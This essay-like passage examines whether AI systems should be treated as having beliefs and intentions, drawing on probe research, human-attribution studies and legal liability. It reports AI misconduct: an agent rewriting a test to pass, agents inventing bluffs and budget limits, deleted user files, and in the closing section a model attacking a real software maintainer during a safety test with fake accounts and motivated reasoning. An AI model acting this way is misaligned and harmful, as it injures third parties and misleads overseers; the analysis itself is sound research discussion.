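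Suppose a programming agent is about to clear a folder, and a probe indicates that it represents the contents as disposable. To test whether it believes this, researchers could tell it that no backup exists, which makes a mistake more serious but isn't evidence about what is in the folder. If the agent had merely accepted that the files were disposable, it should stop taking this for granted. If it believed they were, it might still check, as a careful person would, so the researchers would also need to ask what it expected to find. They could then show it a list of the contents and see whether its answer changed. The probe could help at each stage, but only together with the agent's behaviour.

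Friedman and Duede also question Williams's view that a model with two possible rhymes active at once hasn't committed itself to either. They point out that people who have settled on a plan often keep a second one in mind and carry out the first in a way that leaves the second open. Two active rhymes might therefore be a plan and a fallback. To find out, researchers would have to make the first rhyme unusable partway through a line and see whether the model switched smoothly to the other.

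Friedman and Duede compare research on networks with research on weakly electric fish, which find objects in the dark by sensing distortions in their own electric fields. Biologists had studied how the fish respond to signals that covered the whole body. They realised only after watching the fish hunt that those signals resembled communication from other fish, while prey affected a small area. When they tried narrow signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they had missed. For language models, Friedman and Duede recommend varying the instructions, the type of request, the available tools and the earlier conversation before deciding which internal mechanisms to look for.

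Cappelen and Dever go further and argue that studying a model's mechanisms is neither necessary nor sufficient for discovering its mental states. Anyone who thinks a belief has to be an inner cause will find this too strong, and the addition network shows how much we can learn by examining a model's internals. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) takes the more moderate view that, under the intentional stance, an explicit inner representation might be enough for a belief, but a system could also have the belief without one.

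The dispute affects attempts to build lie detectors for AI. To test a detector, researchers need examples in which they know a model said something it believed to be false. But a change in the conversation can easily change what the model seems to believe, and a model may respond to a described situation by playing a role. If a model says that a locked door is open, it may be lying, mistaken or acting a role, and researchers have to decide which before they can judge whether the detector was right.

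## Whether treating AI as intentional helps people deal with it

Researchers who build lie detectors for AI models need to know what a model believes, but most people who use a model only need to know what it will do next and how to correct it when it goes wrong. Describing the model as if it had beliefs might be the best way to work out both, even if nobody can settle whether it has them.

### The practical argument

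*A Pragmatic Approach to the Intentional Stance* (Papagni and Koeszegi, 2021) makes this case for robots, chatbots and other artificial agents. Its argument can be set out in premises as follows:

1. People without technical training increasingly have to deal with artificial agents, so they have to predict what the agents will do and correct them.
2. They can't do this by working out how the agents' programs operate, because the programs are too complex.
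3. They can do it by ascribing aims, beliefs and reasons to the agents, a skill they have practised on other people since early childhood.
4. So they should treat the agents as if they had intentions.

Papagni and Koeszegi say that treating AI agents as intentional is the only viable strategy for non-experts in everyday social settings. They leave aside whether the agents really have beliefs, and prefer to speak of "seemingly intentional behaviour". They also require that users know before they start that they are dealing with a machine.

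The second premise may hold even for experts. *AI and World Models* argues that a complete theory of a large network would be a list of billions of connection weights, and that the only way to get a prediction from the list would be to run the network. But the same argument also casts doubt on the third premise. The paper compares a network to a program that multiplies by looking up answers in a vast table of unknown origin. Even if the program gets 120 answers right, we have no evidence about the next one. If networks are like this, someone who has seen an agent behave sensibly 120 times has no reason to expect it to do so again, whether they describe it in terms of aims or circuits. This is too pessimistic, since networks often learn general methods, as the one that learned clock arithmetic did. When they do, past behaviour is some guide to future behaviour, though not a guarantee.

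The second premise also leaves out simple mechanical knowledge. Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues (2019), in *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?*, point out that drivers can predict that a car will slow down when they press the brake without knowing how the brakes work. Chatbot users can likewise learn that a second attempt may give a different answer, or that an instruction from much earlier in a conversation may need repeating. They can therefore predict some of a chatbot's behavior without ascribing aims to it or tracing billions of multiplications. So the argument shows that ascribing aims is a useful strategy, but not the only one.

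Papagni and Koeszegi's main example is AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go. In its second game against the champion Lee Sedol, its 37th move was so unusual that commentators wondered whether it was a mistake, but it turned out to be a winning move. Papagni and Koeszegi argue that non-experts could make sense of it only by supposing that AlphaGo wanted to win and believed the move would help. That seems right as an account of how they could understand the move afterwards. But the spectators already assumed that AlphaGo was trying to win, and they still couldn't predict the move or even recognise it as a good one. Knowing a system's aim is most useful for prediction when the observer can also work out how to achieve it.

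### One mistake, two descriptions

Suppose Nadia, who runs a small online shop, asks a coding agent to deal with a failing test. The test checks that a 100-euro order with 20 per cent tax comes to 120 euros, but the shop's program calculates 100. The agent changes the test to expect 100 and reports that all tests now pass.

If Nadia thinks of this as a software fault, she will probably undo the change and run the agent again, which is reasonable because the agent's output is partly random. If she gets the same result, she might make the test file read-only.

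If she asks what the agent was trying to do, she has at least two possible answers. It may have been aiming only to make the test pass, or it may have been aiming for correct invoices but believed that the shop no longer charged tax. In the first case, she should explain that customers must pay the right tax and that the test is there to check this. In the second, she should correct the mistake and look for other places where the agent relied on it. To find out which it was, she could give the agent a failing test about delivery charges. If it rewrites that test too, a mistake about tax can't be the whole explanation.

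From the intentional description, Nadia can also see that the read-only file may not be enough. An agent aiming only to pass the test could write a program that returns 120 for this order and gets every other order wrong. Thinking "the software made a faulty edit" would not lead her to check for that. An engineer could predict the same trick without mentioning aims, by reasoning that training on automatically checked tasks makes edits that tend to pass the checks more likely. But Nadia may know nothing about training, and the practical argument is about people like her.

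The intentional description can also mislead her. If she tells the agent off, it may apologise and promise never to change a test again. She could rely to some extent on an employee's promise the next week, but the agent's may have no effect in a new session unless she or the agent writes it in a file that the agent will read. To avoid being misled, she needs to know this simple mechanical fact.

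### How far people take the stance

*The Intentional Stance Toward Robots* (Thellman and Ziemke, 2019) separates four questions that researchers often conflate: whether robots have minds, whether people think they do, which mental states people ascribe to them, and whether ascribing those states helps people predict what robots will do. The answers can differ. For example, viewers explain Donald Duck's behaviour by his anger at the chipmunks stealing his popcorn, but don't believe he has a mind. Datteri (2025) likewise notes that people can ascribe beliefs to a robot without thinking the beliefs exist, and that few experiments have set out to study whether people think such beliefs are real.

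Most of the research concerns the third question. Marchesi and colleagues designed a questionnaire with 34 stories about iCub, a humanoid robot, each told in three photographs. For each story, respondents move a slider between two explanations of what the robot is doing. One explanation is mechanical and might mention calibration, while the other is mental and might mention curiosity. The slider starts in the middle, and the researchers convert its final position to a score from 0 (completely mechanical) to 100 (completely mental).

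The average score among 106 Italian speakers was 40.73, slightly towards the mechanical end. Averages for individual stories ranged from about 10 to 78, so the situation made a large difference even though the robot was the same. Of the 89 participants with no experience of robots, 62 averaged below 50 and 27 averaged above it. Their individual answers tended towards the two ends of the scale, so the overall average doesn't represent a typical answer.

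The researchers supplied both explanations, so the scores measure which one people found more plausible, not which they would have thought of themselves. The test also lacked a human comparison. The researchers tried to make one, but participants found it strange to explain a person's behaviour mechanically. In *The Intentional Stance Test-2*, Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska (2021) later used two further studies to develop and validate a version of the test that measures how much individuals differ.

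Thellman, Silvervarg and Ziemke (2017), in *Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior*, compared how people judge a robot and a person. They showed 90 Swedish university students pictures and descriptions of eight events in a kitchen, such as mopping the floor or burning a cake. The character was a woman for 47 of the students and a humanoid robot for the other 43. On a seven-point scale, the students rated the intentionality of the behaviour at an average of 4.14 for the woman and 4.16 for the robot. They thought the woman had somewhat more control over what she did, at 4.61 against 4.08.

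The average intentionality scores for the woman and the robot were nearly equal, but the scores differed slightly within each type of behaviour. Desirable behaviour scored 5.40 for the woman and 5.00 for the robot. For the overall averages to match, undesirable behaviour must have scored about 2.9 for the woman and 3.3 for the robot, though the difference for undesirable behaviour was not statistically significant.

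People may ascribe mental states without naming them. Someone who says that a robot turned back because the door was locked may be treating the locked door as the robot's reason, without saying that the robot "knew" anything. De Graaf and Malle argue in *People's Explanations of Robot Behavior Subtly Reveal Mental State Inferences* (2019) that people's explanations of robots contain such inferences.

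But people ascribe intentions to robots more readily in some settings than in others. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Make Art?* (2022), Mikalonytė and Kneer describe two experiments on robot painters with a total of 693 participants. In the first, 254 people read about a person or a robot who either decided to make an abstract painting or knocked over some paint by accident. When a person had decided to paint, participants on average agreed that the painter wanted to make a painting, believed they were making one and did so intentionally. When a robot had decided to paint, the average ratings were not significantly above the midpoint of the scale, although the story said that the robot "decides to create a piece of art". Participants were almost as willing to call the robot's painting art as the person's, but much less willing to call the robot an artist. Perhaps people more readily accept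 that a robot mops a floor on purpose than that it wants to paint.

All these studies used written scenarios or pictures. *Intentional Mindset Toward Robots* objects that such surveys record what people think when they consider a robot's behaviour, which may differ from their direct reactions to it.

Brain recordings can show reactions that people don't report. Rao, Wu and Cai (2025), in *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance*, used irony because it depends on what the speaker means. If someone says they have eaten fried chicken all day and gets the reply "You ate so healthily!", the reply is either a joke or a misunderstanding. The researchers recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 59 Mandarin speakers as they read short dialogues like this. They told 30 participants that a person had written the replies and 29 that an AI companion had. Both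 groups read the same replies.

Participants who thought the replies came from an AI were significantly less likely to read the mismatched ones as ironic. Two brain responses to irony were also weaker in that group. One comes about a fifth of a second after the critical word and reflects early processing of its meaning. The other starts after about half a second, and the researchers think it reflects the effort of rejecting the literal meaning and working out what the speaker intended. Rao and colleagues had predicted equal responses if people fully took the intentional stance towards the AI, and mostly judgements of "misunderstanding" if they didn't take it at all. They concluded that people partially take this stance. But participants were reading other people's supposed conversations, and might react differently to an AI companion they had talked to themselves.

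People may also take the stance only when it is useful. Papagni and Koeszegi discuss an earlier brain-scanning experiment in which people played rock-paper-scissors against a person, a robot and a program that chose at random. Participants treated the person as having intentions but showed no significant sign of treating the robot that way. One suggested explanation is that the game involves so little strategy that thinking about the robot's intentions would hardly have helped.

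None of these experiments measured whether people who ascribed intentions to a system predicted its behavior any better. They show that people take the intentional stance more in some situations than in others, but not that it helps them. In 2019 Thellman and Ziemke wrote that the stance's usefulness for predicting robots "remains largely unassessed".

### Evidence that it helps

Thellman and Ziemke proposed to fill the gap with false-belief tests, which psychologists developed for studying children. Suppose Nadia's agent reads a file that gives the delivery charge as 5 euros, and her colleague changes the figure to 7 while the agent is working on something else. A person is then asked which figure the agent will use in its next invoice. If the agent doesn't read the file again, the correct answer is 5. Someone who answers 7 has forgotten that the agent's information is out of date. The test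 needs a false belief because if the agent's information were correct, a person could predict its behaviour just by looking at the file.

This would show whether people can keep track of what an agent knows, but not that they need to think of the agent as having beliefs, because an engineer could get the answer by reasoning that the old figure is still in the agent's input. To compare the two ways of thinking, researchers would have to teach each to a different group and see which group made better predictions.

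The most relevant evidence on language models comes from *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026). Riedl and Weidmann analysed data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with one of two language models. Working alone, the people got 55.5 per cent right, GPT-4o got 71 per cent, and Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model, got 39 per cent. After adjusting for question difficulty, Riedl and Weidmann estimate that working with GPT-4o raised people's scores by 24 percentage points, and working with Llama by 16.

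Surprisingly, people gained a lot from a model that did worse than they did. They improved on questions that the model couldn't answer alone, so they weren't simply copying. Riedl and Weidmann also found that skill at working with a model is partly separate from skill at answering questions. The correlation between the two was at most 0.64, so some people who did well alone were not especially good at working with a model.

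To explain the difference, the researchers scored people's messages for signs of theory of mind, the ability to represent what someone else knows and intends. People who were better at inferring what the model knew did better when working with it, but no better on their own. The quality of the model's replies also varied with how much perspective-taking a person showed from moment to moment. This second result can't be due only to some people being cleverer or more experienced than others.

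Even so, Riedl and Weidmann did not randomly assign people to think about what the model knew. A message that explains the background to a problem may score well for perspective-taking, and it may also get a better reply because it gives the model more information. The writer might have included the background out of habit, or because they knew that language models respond to detail. So the study is good evidence that keeping track of what a model knows helps, but weaker evidence that regarding the model as a thinker does. They call theory of mind a "candidate mechanism".

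They also compared these conversations with an older experiment in which 1,621 people answered questions alone or with AI advice that they couldn't discuss. The advice helped people when the AI was right, but on every question the AI got wrong, people with advice did worse than people working alone. If the intentional stance helps partly by prompting people to question and correct an agent, we would expect it to help less when they can't reply.

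Thellman and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were more willing to engage in joint attention with a robot, which means attending to the same thing as the robot, when they treated it as having intentions. This could make it easier for people and robots to work together, but following a robot's gaze helps only if the robot is looking at something worth attending to.

The same problem arises with advice. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, asked 410 American adults which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, participants saw what they believed was ChatGPT's choice and could change their own. The advice actually came from people who had done the task earlier, so the researchers could control its accuracy. Participants also rated how capable ChatGPT was of ten mental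 states related to intelligence, such as planning and knowing, and ten related to experience, such as fear and happiness.

People who credited ChatGPT with more intelligence took its advice more often, while those who credited it with more capacity for experiences such as emotions took it slightly less often. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that users may see an emotional system as volatile or biased, and so as a poor source of facts. People who rated ChatGPT as more conscious said they trusted it more in general, but they were no more likely to take its advice.

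Taking the advice didn't improve people's answers. They were right 62.7 per cent of the time before seeing it and 63.1 per cent afterwards, a difference that could easily be chance. The advice was right 62.5 per cent of the time, so people had little to gain by following it. The experiment shows that people who ascribe intelligence to a model rely on it more. It doesn't show that they use it better, or that the ascription caused the reliance, since the researchers measured people's views of ChatGPT without trying to change them.

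### Where the comparison with people misleads

Participants in the advice experiment had little idea how good the advice was. Those who received more accurate advice were no more likely to accept it. Participants also accepted advice about as often in the second half of the task as in the first, although many had received a lot of wrong advice by then. But they had little chance to learn how accurate it was, because the task had only 40 questions and the advice agreed with their own answer on most of them.

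Human-like features can increase trust without making a system more trustworthy. Colombatto and colleagues cite research showing that people trust a self-driving vehicle more if it has a name, a gender and a voice, even when these don't affect how well it drives. People are also slower to lose trust in a human-like agent after seeing it make mistakes.

The opposite error is to expect human common sense from a system that lacks it. Papagni and Koeszegi mention that after an accident involving one of Uber's self-driving cars, some people were surprised that the car didn't account for jaywalking. Any human driver would know that pedestrians can jaywalk, so people who thought of the car as a driver assumed it knew that too.

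People make similar mistakes with language models. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2025) describe earlier work by Vafa and colleagues in which participants saw how a person or a language model did on one task and guessed how that person or model would do on another. The participants guessed well for people but badly for language models. A person who does well at a hard task will usually do well at easier ones. A user who assumes the same of a coding agent may see it rewrite a large program and conclude that it can safely clear out a folder unsupervised.

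He and colleagues then tested whether people can predict a model's choices when there is no right answer. Participants made economic choices, for example about risk or sharing money. They then predicted what GPT-4o would choose in the same situations on behalf of a human user, and received a bonus if they were close. In every problem, their average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. Individuals also tended to predict that GPT-4o would choose as they had.

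He and colleagues model the two errors with a formula. Let a be the choice a person would like the AI to make, m the average of what people would like, and b the difference between m and the AI's real choice. The person expects the AI to choose

ρa + (1 − ρ)m + rb

where ρ and r are between 0 and 1. If ρ is 0 and r is 1, the person predicts perfectly. A higher ρ means that they project more of their own preferences onto the AI, and a lower r means that they overlook more of the difference between it and people in general.

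Suppose the average person would put 40 per cent of some savings into shares, Lena would put in 60, and the AI would put in 70. The difference b between the AI and the average person is 30. If ρ is 0.5 and r is 0.2, Lena expects the AI to choose 30 + 20 + 6 = 56. She expects its choice to be 4 points from hers, but it will be 10 points away. In the model, the loss is the square of this distance, so she expects a loss of 16 but the actual loss is 100. If the effort of studying the decision and making it herself is equivalent to a loss of 50, she will delegate it to the AI when she shouldn't.

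Improving the AI can even make such a person worse off. Take someone with average preferences who notices only half of the difference between the AI and people. If the AI is 20 points off, they expect it to be 10 off and to lose 100, so they give up the 50 to decide for themselves. If developers reduce the difference to 12, the person expects to lose only 36, so they delegate and actually lose 144.

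Experience with AI didn't make people's predictions more accurate. In a further experiment by He and colleagues, participants predicted other people's choices. They projected their own preferences about as strongly as people did with AI, but their predictions were considerably more accurate. Projection evidently hurts accuracy less when the other party really is similar. The results for GPT-4o may not carry over to newer models, whose choices could be closer to what people expect. He and colleagues think the tendency to project is more likely to last, because it doesn't depend on what the model actually chooses.

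This doesn't count against every use of the intentional stance, because we can take the stance without assuming that a system wants what we want. Someone could correctly ascribe to GPT-4o an unusual attitude to risk, for example. But people seem to assume that a system has the aims they would have, and the practical argument relies on a skill that they learned by dealing with other people.

In a wider review of the dangers, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) group 21 concerns about treating AI as human-like into five categories: epistemic, affective, normative, those about human agency, and those about society and its institutions. They also propose the term "linguistic pareidolia" for seeing a mind behind fluent language, by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. Knowing that the other party is a computer may not prevent it.

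Cappelen and Dever point out that the impression of talking to someone soon wears off with ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, but persists with current models. Freire and colleagues object that better performance may only strengthen the illusion. But the persistence is informative for someone who wants to predict a model, because ELIZA lost its appeal when its answers stopped making sense. The objection is stronger against people who conclude that the model understands or cares about them.

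That conclusion matters most for emotional reliance, since people may come to treat a chatbot as a friend. Colombatto and colleagues found that more frequent users of companion apps ascribed more consciousness to ChatGPT but took its advice in the quiz less often. The study didn't measure emotional dependence, and it can't show whether using companion apps leads people to see AI as conscious or whether people who see it that way are drawn to the apps. It does suggest that the people most inclined to see a model as having feelings are not necessarily the most inclined to believe its answers about population figures.

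A company can also exploit the intentional stance. Papagni and Koeszegi borrow a distinction between two kinds of deception by machines. A machine can signal a capacity or inner state that it lacks, as when a chatbot with no feelings says "I care about you", or it can hide a capacity that it has, such as recording personal data. They agree that the second kind is more dangerous. They deny that designing an agent to seem intentional is deceptive in itself, provided that users know what it is, but they accept that companies can use such an agent to deceive.

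Telling users that they are dealing with a machine wouldn't prevent all such deception. A shopping assistant could openly describe itself as an AI and talk as if it wanted to save its users money, even though its developer had trained it to favour products that pay a commission. Users who predicted its recommendations from its apparent aim would get them wrong and pay too much. They would do better to ascribe to it the aim of earning commission. So people who rely on the intentional stance need to know what a system has been trained to do, as well as that it is an AI.

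### Ascribing less

One compromise is to ascribe aims to AI systems but not feelings. Psychologists already distinguish two dimensions in how people think about minds. Agency includes planning and self-control, while experience includes pain and pleasure. Freire and colleagues suggest calling a system an "agentic tool" if it can pursue goals with some independence but people set its objectives and limits. The term is meant to allow for autonomous action without implying human-like motives or moral responsibility. The researchers recommend describing each system by the capacities it has demonstrated.

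Many people already make this compromise. In the advice experiment, participants rated ChatGPT an average of 59 out of 100 for intelligence and 12 for experience. The experiment is also the closest thing to a test of the proposal. People who rated ChatGPT high on intelligence and low on experience followed its advice most readily, although the advice was no better than their own guesses. Not attributing feelings to a model may discourage emotional attachment, but it doesn't stop people from relying on the model too much.

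Separating an AI's aims from its competence would also help. Nadia can suppose that her agent is trying to produce correct invoices and still doubt that it knows the tax rules. Intelligence ratings like those in the advice experiment combine planning and deciding with knowing and memory, so they can't show whether people who make this distinction use advice more wisely.

Papagni and Koeszegi propose that people should treat an agent as intentional while it behaves rationally, and switch to a mechanical description when it doesn't. If a robot vacuum cleaner breaks down, for example, wondering what it wanted doesn't help. They want designers to make switching easy in both directions, though people sometimes switch without any help. Papagni and Koeszegi describe a video game in which armed mercenaries hunt the player but stop fighting whenever they are in water, which leaves them open to attack.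 This behaviour made so little sense that it undermined the impression that the mercenaries had intentions.

Behaviour can look irrational because the observer has missed the reason for it. Anyone who had switched to a mechanical description at AlphaGo's 37th move would have dismissed a winning move as a malfunction. Papagni and Koeszegi therefore suggest that the agent should explain itself, so that the user can tell an unfamiliar strategy from an internal fault. Relying on such explanations is risky with language models, because they can make them up, as one did in the "bread" experiment.

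A user could instead judge a description in terms of aims by whether correcting the agent works. If Nadia explains what the test is for and the agent stops changing it, the description is useful. If she explains three times and the agent makes the same edit each time, she should stop explaining and check whether it is receiving her instructions at all.

Papagni and Koeszegi base their proposal on a review of earlier research, not on an experiment. A proper test would randomly assign users of the same agent to describe it by its aims, to describe it mechanically, or to switch between the two descriptions when their predictions fail. It would then compare how well each group predicted the agent's next actions and how quickly they corrected its mistakes. Those mistakes would need to include both misunderstood instructions, which would favour describing the agent by its aims, and technical faults,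 which would favour describing it mechanically.

Some precautions work whether or not people treat AI as intentional. *AI and World Models* recommends enclosing a network in a separate system that can veto its harmful outputs, so that safety doesn't depend on predicting what the network will do. The developer whose files Claude Code deleted had relied on an instruction, as people do with colleagues. If the agent hadn't had permission to delete the original files, they would have survived regardless of what it was trying to do.

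## Treating AI conduct as intentional when assigning responsibility

Limiting an agent's permissions can help prevent damage. Once damage has happened, people have to decide who should pay for it and how to stop it happening again, and both decisions can depend on whether anyone meant to cause it. As with the developer's deleted files, the right precaution depends on whether the agent made a mistake or did what it was trying to do.

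### What lawyers mean by intent

The Model Penal Code, a model statute that many American states have drawn on, ranks four states of mind from most to least blameworthy. Suppose a builder knocks down a wall and it crushes a neighbour's car. The builder acted with purpose if they meant to crush the car, and with knowledge if they only wanted to remove the wall but were practically certain it would fall on the car. They were reckless if they knew of a substantial and unjustifiable risk to the car and went ahead anyway, and negligent if they failed to notice a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed.

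Only purpose is close to what philosophers usually mean by intention. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, explain that in tort law, which deals with compensation for harm, knowing with substantial certainty that the harm would follow is enough to establish intent. Suppose Bob knew that burning down his garage would destroy Alice's car. By the formal test of intention, he didn't intend to destroy it, but if Alice sued him, an American court could find that he did.

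Courts sometimes find intent where nobody had the relevant state of mind. In Lucy v. Zehmer, a Virginia case from 1954, Zehmer said he was joking when he agreed to sell his farm. The court enforced the sale because his words and conduct had given the buyer good reason to think he was serious. Courts also convict companies of crimes by attributing an employee's state of mind to the company, or by adding together what several employees knew.

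Gervais and Nay conclude that legal intent is a tool for allocating responsibility, not a description of someone's mental state. The examples of the farm and the convicted companies support this well. Gervais and Nay also point out that courts infer criminal intent from conduct, but this is weaker support. The jury still wants to know what the defendant was trying to do, just as a doctor who infers an infection from a fever wants to know about the infection.

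### Attribution without personhood

Gervais and Nay don't want AI systems to become legal persons. They divide the legal questions into three layers. The status layer covers whether a system has rights and can own property or go to court. The attribution layer covers whether a court should treat what the system did as intentional, and whose act it was in law. The governance layer covers ways of managing risk and compensating victims, such as regulation and compulsory insurance. A court can decide attribution without deciding status. For example, American statutes already recognise contracts that software made without anyone reviewing them, and enforcing such a contract doesn't require giving the software any rights.

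One proposal lists five factors for deciding whether to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose. The case is stronger if the system chose its own means, if it kept adapting towards one goal when it met obstacles, or if its design leads people to trust it. The case is also stronger if the designers can't reconstruct why the system acted as it did, or if it works in a risky field such as healthcare or with vulnerable people such as children. The same conduct might count as intentional in a claim for compensation but not in a criminal case.

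Only the first two factors are evidence that a system has a purpose. The other three are reasons for holding someone liable, and they would be equally good reasons if the system had no purposes. An agent isn't more purposeful because its users are children or because engineers can't explain it. A court that used all five factors could call an agent's conduct intentional mainly because the victim was vulnerable, and readers of the judgment might then think the agent had an aim that nobody had shown.

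Gervais and Nay report two experiments relevant to the first two factors. In one, an agent had to build a web server with a login system while its environment produced failures such as missing software and corrupted settings. Over 50 trials, the agent often changed its approach but never changed its goal. It succeeded most often when all four kinds of failure occurred together, apparently because it then abandoned its first method instead of patching it. In the other experiment, two agents negotiated a software licence 100 times. They reached agreement every time, and they made up budget limits that weren't in their instructions.

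It isn't very surprising that the agent kept to its goal in the server task, which had nothing like the messages about emissions that pushed the agent towards a rival goal in the simulated investment fund. The invented budget limits are more useful to a court because they show what someone who deploys a negotiating agent should expect.

Their main legal example is Garcia v. Character.AI, a lawsuit over the suicide of a fourteen-year-old who had become intensely attached to a chatbot. According to the complaint, he had withdrawn from other relationships, and the chatbot didn't direct him to outside help when he expressed suicidal thoughts. The claims were for wrongful death, negligence and product liability. The defendants argued that the chatbot was a neutral tool for users' creative expression and that its output was protected speech.

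The court refused to end the case before trial on this ground. In Gervais and Nay's account, it considered how the chatbot adapted to its user, whether the defendants should have foreseen emotional dependence, and whether their design decisions created an unreasonable risk. It didn't treat the chatbot's lack of consciousness as decisive.

Several of the five factors are clearly present, because the chatbot adapted its replies, its design invited trust, and its users included children. But the intention that matters is the company's in choosing features that encouraged people to keep talking. Nobody had to show that the chatbot intended anything, so the case is at least as good an example for lawyers who would leave machine intent out.

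### Risky agents without intentions

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, assume that current AI agents don't have intentions the way people do. If liability depended on intention, a company might escape it by giving a job to a machine. Ayres and Balkin would therefore use objective standards, which usually compare what someone did with what a reasonable person would have done, whatever they were thinking. These standards would apply to the people who design, deploy and use AI, whom Ayres and Balkin call "the real parties in interest".

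The premise was about the agents of 2024, but the proposal doesn't depend on it. A company that deployed an agent carelessly would still have been careless if the agent turned out to have intentions.

To compare the two approaches, suppose that Maria, a car dealer, has her copy of the model haggle with Tom over a van. Although Maria never told it to lie, it tells Tom that another buyer has offered 6,200, when nobody has. Tom pays 6,300, learns the truth and sues.

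Fraud normally requires a statement that the speaker knows is false and makes in order to influence someone. On Gervais and Nay's approach, a court could treat the agent's statement as intentional and attribute it to Maria, because people are generally liable for misrepresentations their agents make within their authority. Tom would have to prove that Maria had authorised the agent to negotiate, that the agent invented the rival offer in order to raise the price, and that he lost money by reasonably relying on it. Tom's case would be stronger if the agent's notes mentioned no other buyer, or if the agent had invented a second offer when he hesitated.

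Under Ayres and Balkin's approach, Tom would have to show that Maria failed to take reasonable care, perhaps by not testing the agent for bluffing or by ignoring earlier complaints, and that her failure cost him money. He wouldn't have to prove anything about what the agent was trying to do. He might also have a claim against the developer for releasing a negotiating agent that predictably bluffs.

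| What happened | If the court attributes the agent's intent to Maria | If the court holds Maria to reasonable care |
|---|---|---|
| The agent bluffed and Maria had been careless | Liable for fraud | Liable for negligence |
| The agent bluffed although Maria had taken every reasonable precaution | Liable for fraud | Probably not liable |
| The agent mistook an old email for a new offer, and a simple check would have caught it | Not liable for fraud | Liable for negligence |

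The second case is the best argument for attributing intent, because Maria would otherwise keep the profit from a lie. Legislators could get the same result by making dealers liable even when they had been careful. But the law would then treat a lie and an honest mistake alike, whereas courts can now award extra damages for intentional wrongs. Tom could also bring both claims, since neither rules out the other.

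Gervais and Nay wouldn't prosecute the agent, because they think punishment makes sense only for something that can deserve blame. They would ask whether Maria had been reckless. If she knew that such agents invent offers and still used one without safeguards, she would have consciously disregarded a risk, which is worse than failing to notice it. Refusing to test the agent wouldn't protect her, because courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

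### An attack during a safety test

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested how well advanced AI models could carry out cyberattacks. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the task was to retrieve a protected piece of data, the "flag", from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off. In 9 of 43 runs, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took actions beyond the task that affected real people and organisations.

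AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that in the most serious run, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt failed, and AISI found no real-world harm.

In its reasoning, the model referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", meaning characters in the exercise. AISI wrote in its first technical paper on the incident, quoted on Simon Willison's Weblog, that it was uncertain how far the model had recognised that they were real. The model may have mistakenly believed they were fictional. It may have been aiming for the flag and not cared whether the maintainer was real. Less plausibly, it may have been aiming to harm someone.

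Changing the facts of the case can help distinguish these explanations. If the model made an honest mistake, it should stop once it has good evidence that the maintainer is real. If it was indifferent, it should carry on until someone forbids the attack or it finds an easier way to the flag. If it aimed to do harm, it should attack even when it already has the flag.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, made such changes for AISI. Agents on long tasks periodically replace the record of their work with a summary. The researchers took a summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with another program imitating the internet so that the model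 couldn't reach anyone. Separately, they asked the model whether the attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the task.

With about four additions, the model said more often than not that the attack would be harmful and outside the task. But it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

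Correcting the mistake didn't stop the attack, which is strong evidence that an honest mistake was not the whole explanation. The prohibition usually did stop it, as we would expect if the model was indifferent to the maintainer rather than hostile. In legal terms, that looks more like knowledge or recklessness than purpose. But although the replays changed what the model knew about the maintainer, they didn't give it the flag in advance. Doing so would have tested more directly whether it had any other aim.

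The model's reasoning also suggests indifference. In one passage it noticed that a real user was active in an online discussion, supposed that the set-up was "presumably staged", and continued planning. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of justification they considered clearly invalid. For example, the model often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human using such an assistant would have the same file.

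Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 gave more of these invalid justifications than any other model they tested. All the clearly invalid justifications they found, from any model, supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. If the models had simply been confused, some of the justifications should have supported the conclusion that the maintainer was real. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and think the likely motive was to complete the task.

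### What the replays leave open

The knowledge a model showed when questioned may not have been available to it during the attack. The researchers asked their questions separately from the task, and a question about harm may prompt reasoning that the task doesn't. Across the models they examined, only 11 to 57 per cent of attack runs included explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. A builder who would have mentioned the car if asked, but never thought about it while knocking down the wall, was negligent rather than reckless. The same may be true of the models in some of these runs.

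The additions also left contradictory statements in the summary, which the model discussed in its reasoning in one run. The model may have given the new information less weight than it would have given a direct message from a user. The maintainer was also simulated in the replays, unlike in July, so a model that concluded this was right.

Järviniemi and colleagues then tested eight models in 100 other simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60 per cent of samples, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent, and the other six in 8 per cent or fewer. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is hard to interpret because the model stated in 89 per cent of its runs that the results it was getting were fabricated.

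The models' reasons for stopping are evidence of their aims. When Mythos 5 didn't complete an attack, it mainly cited practical obstacles in its reasoning. This suggests that it had meant to carry out the attack, just as someone who gives up a burglary because the window won't open had meant to burgle the house. When Opus 5, another Claude model, didn't complete an attack, it mainly reasoned that the attack would be harmful or outside the task.

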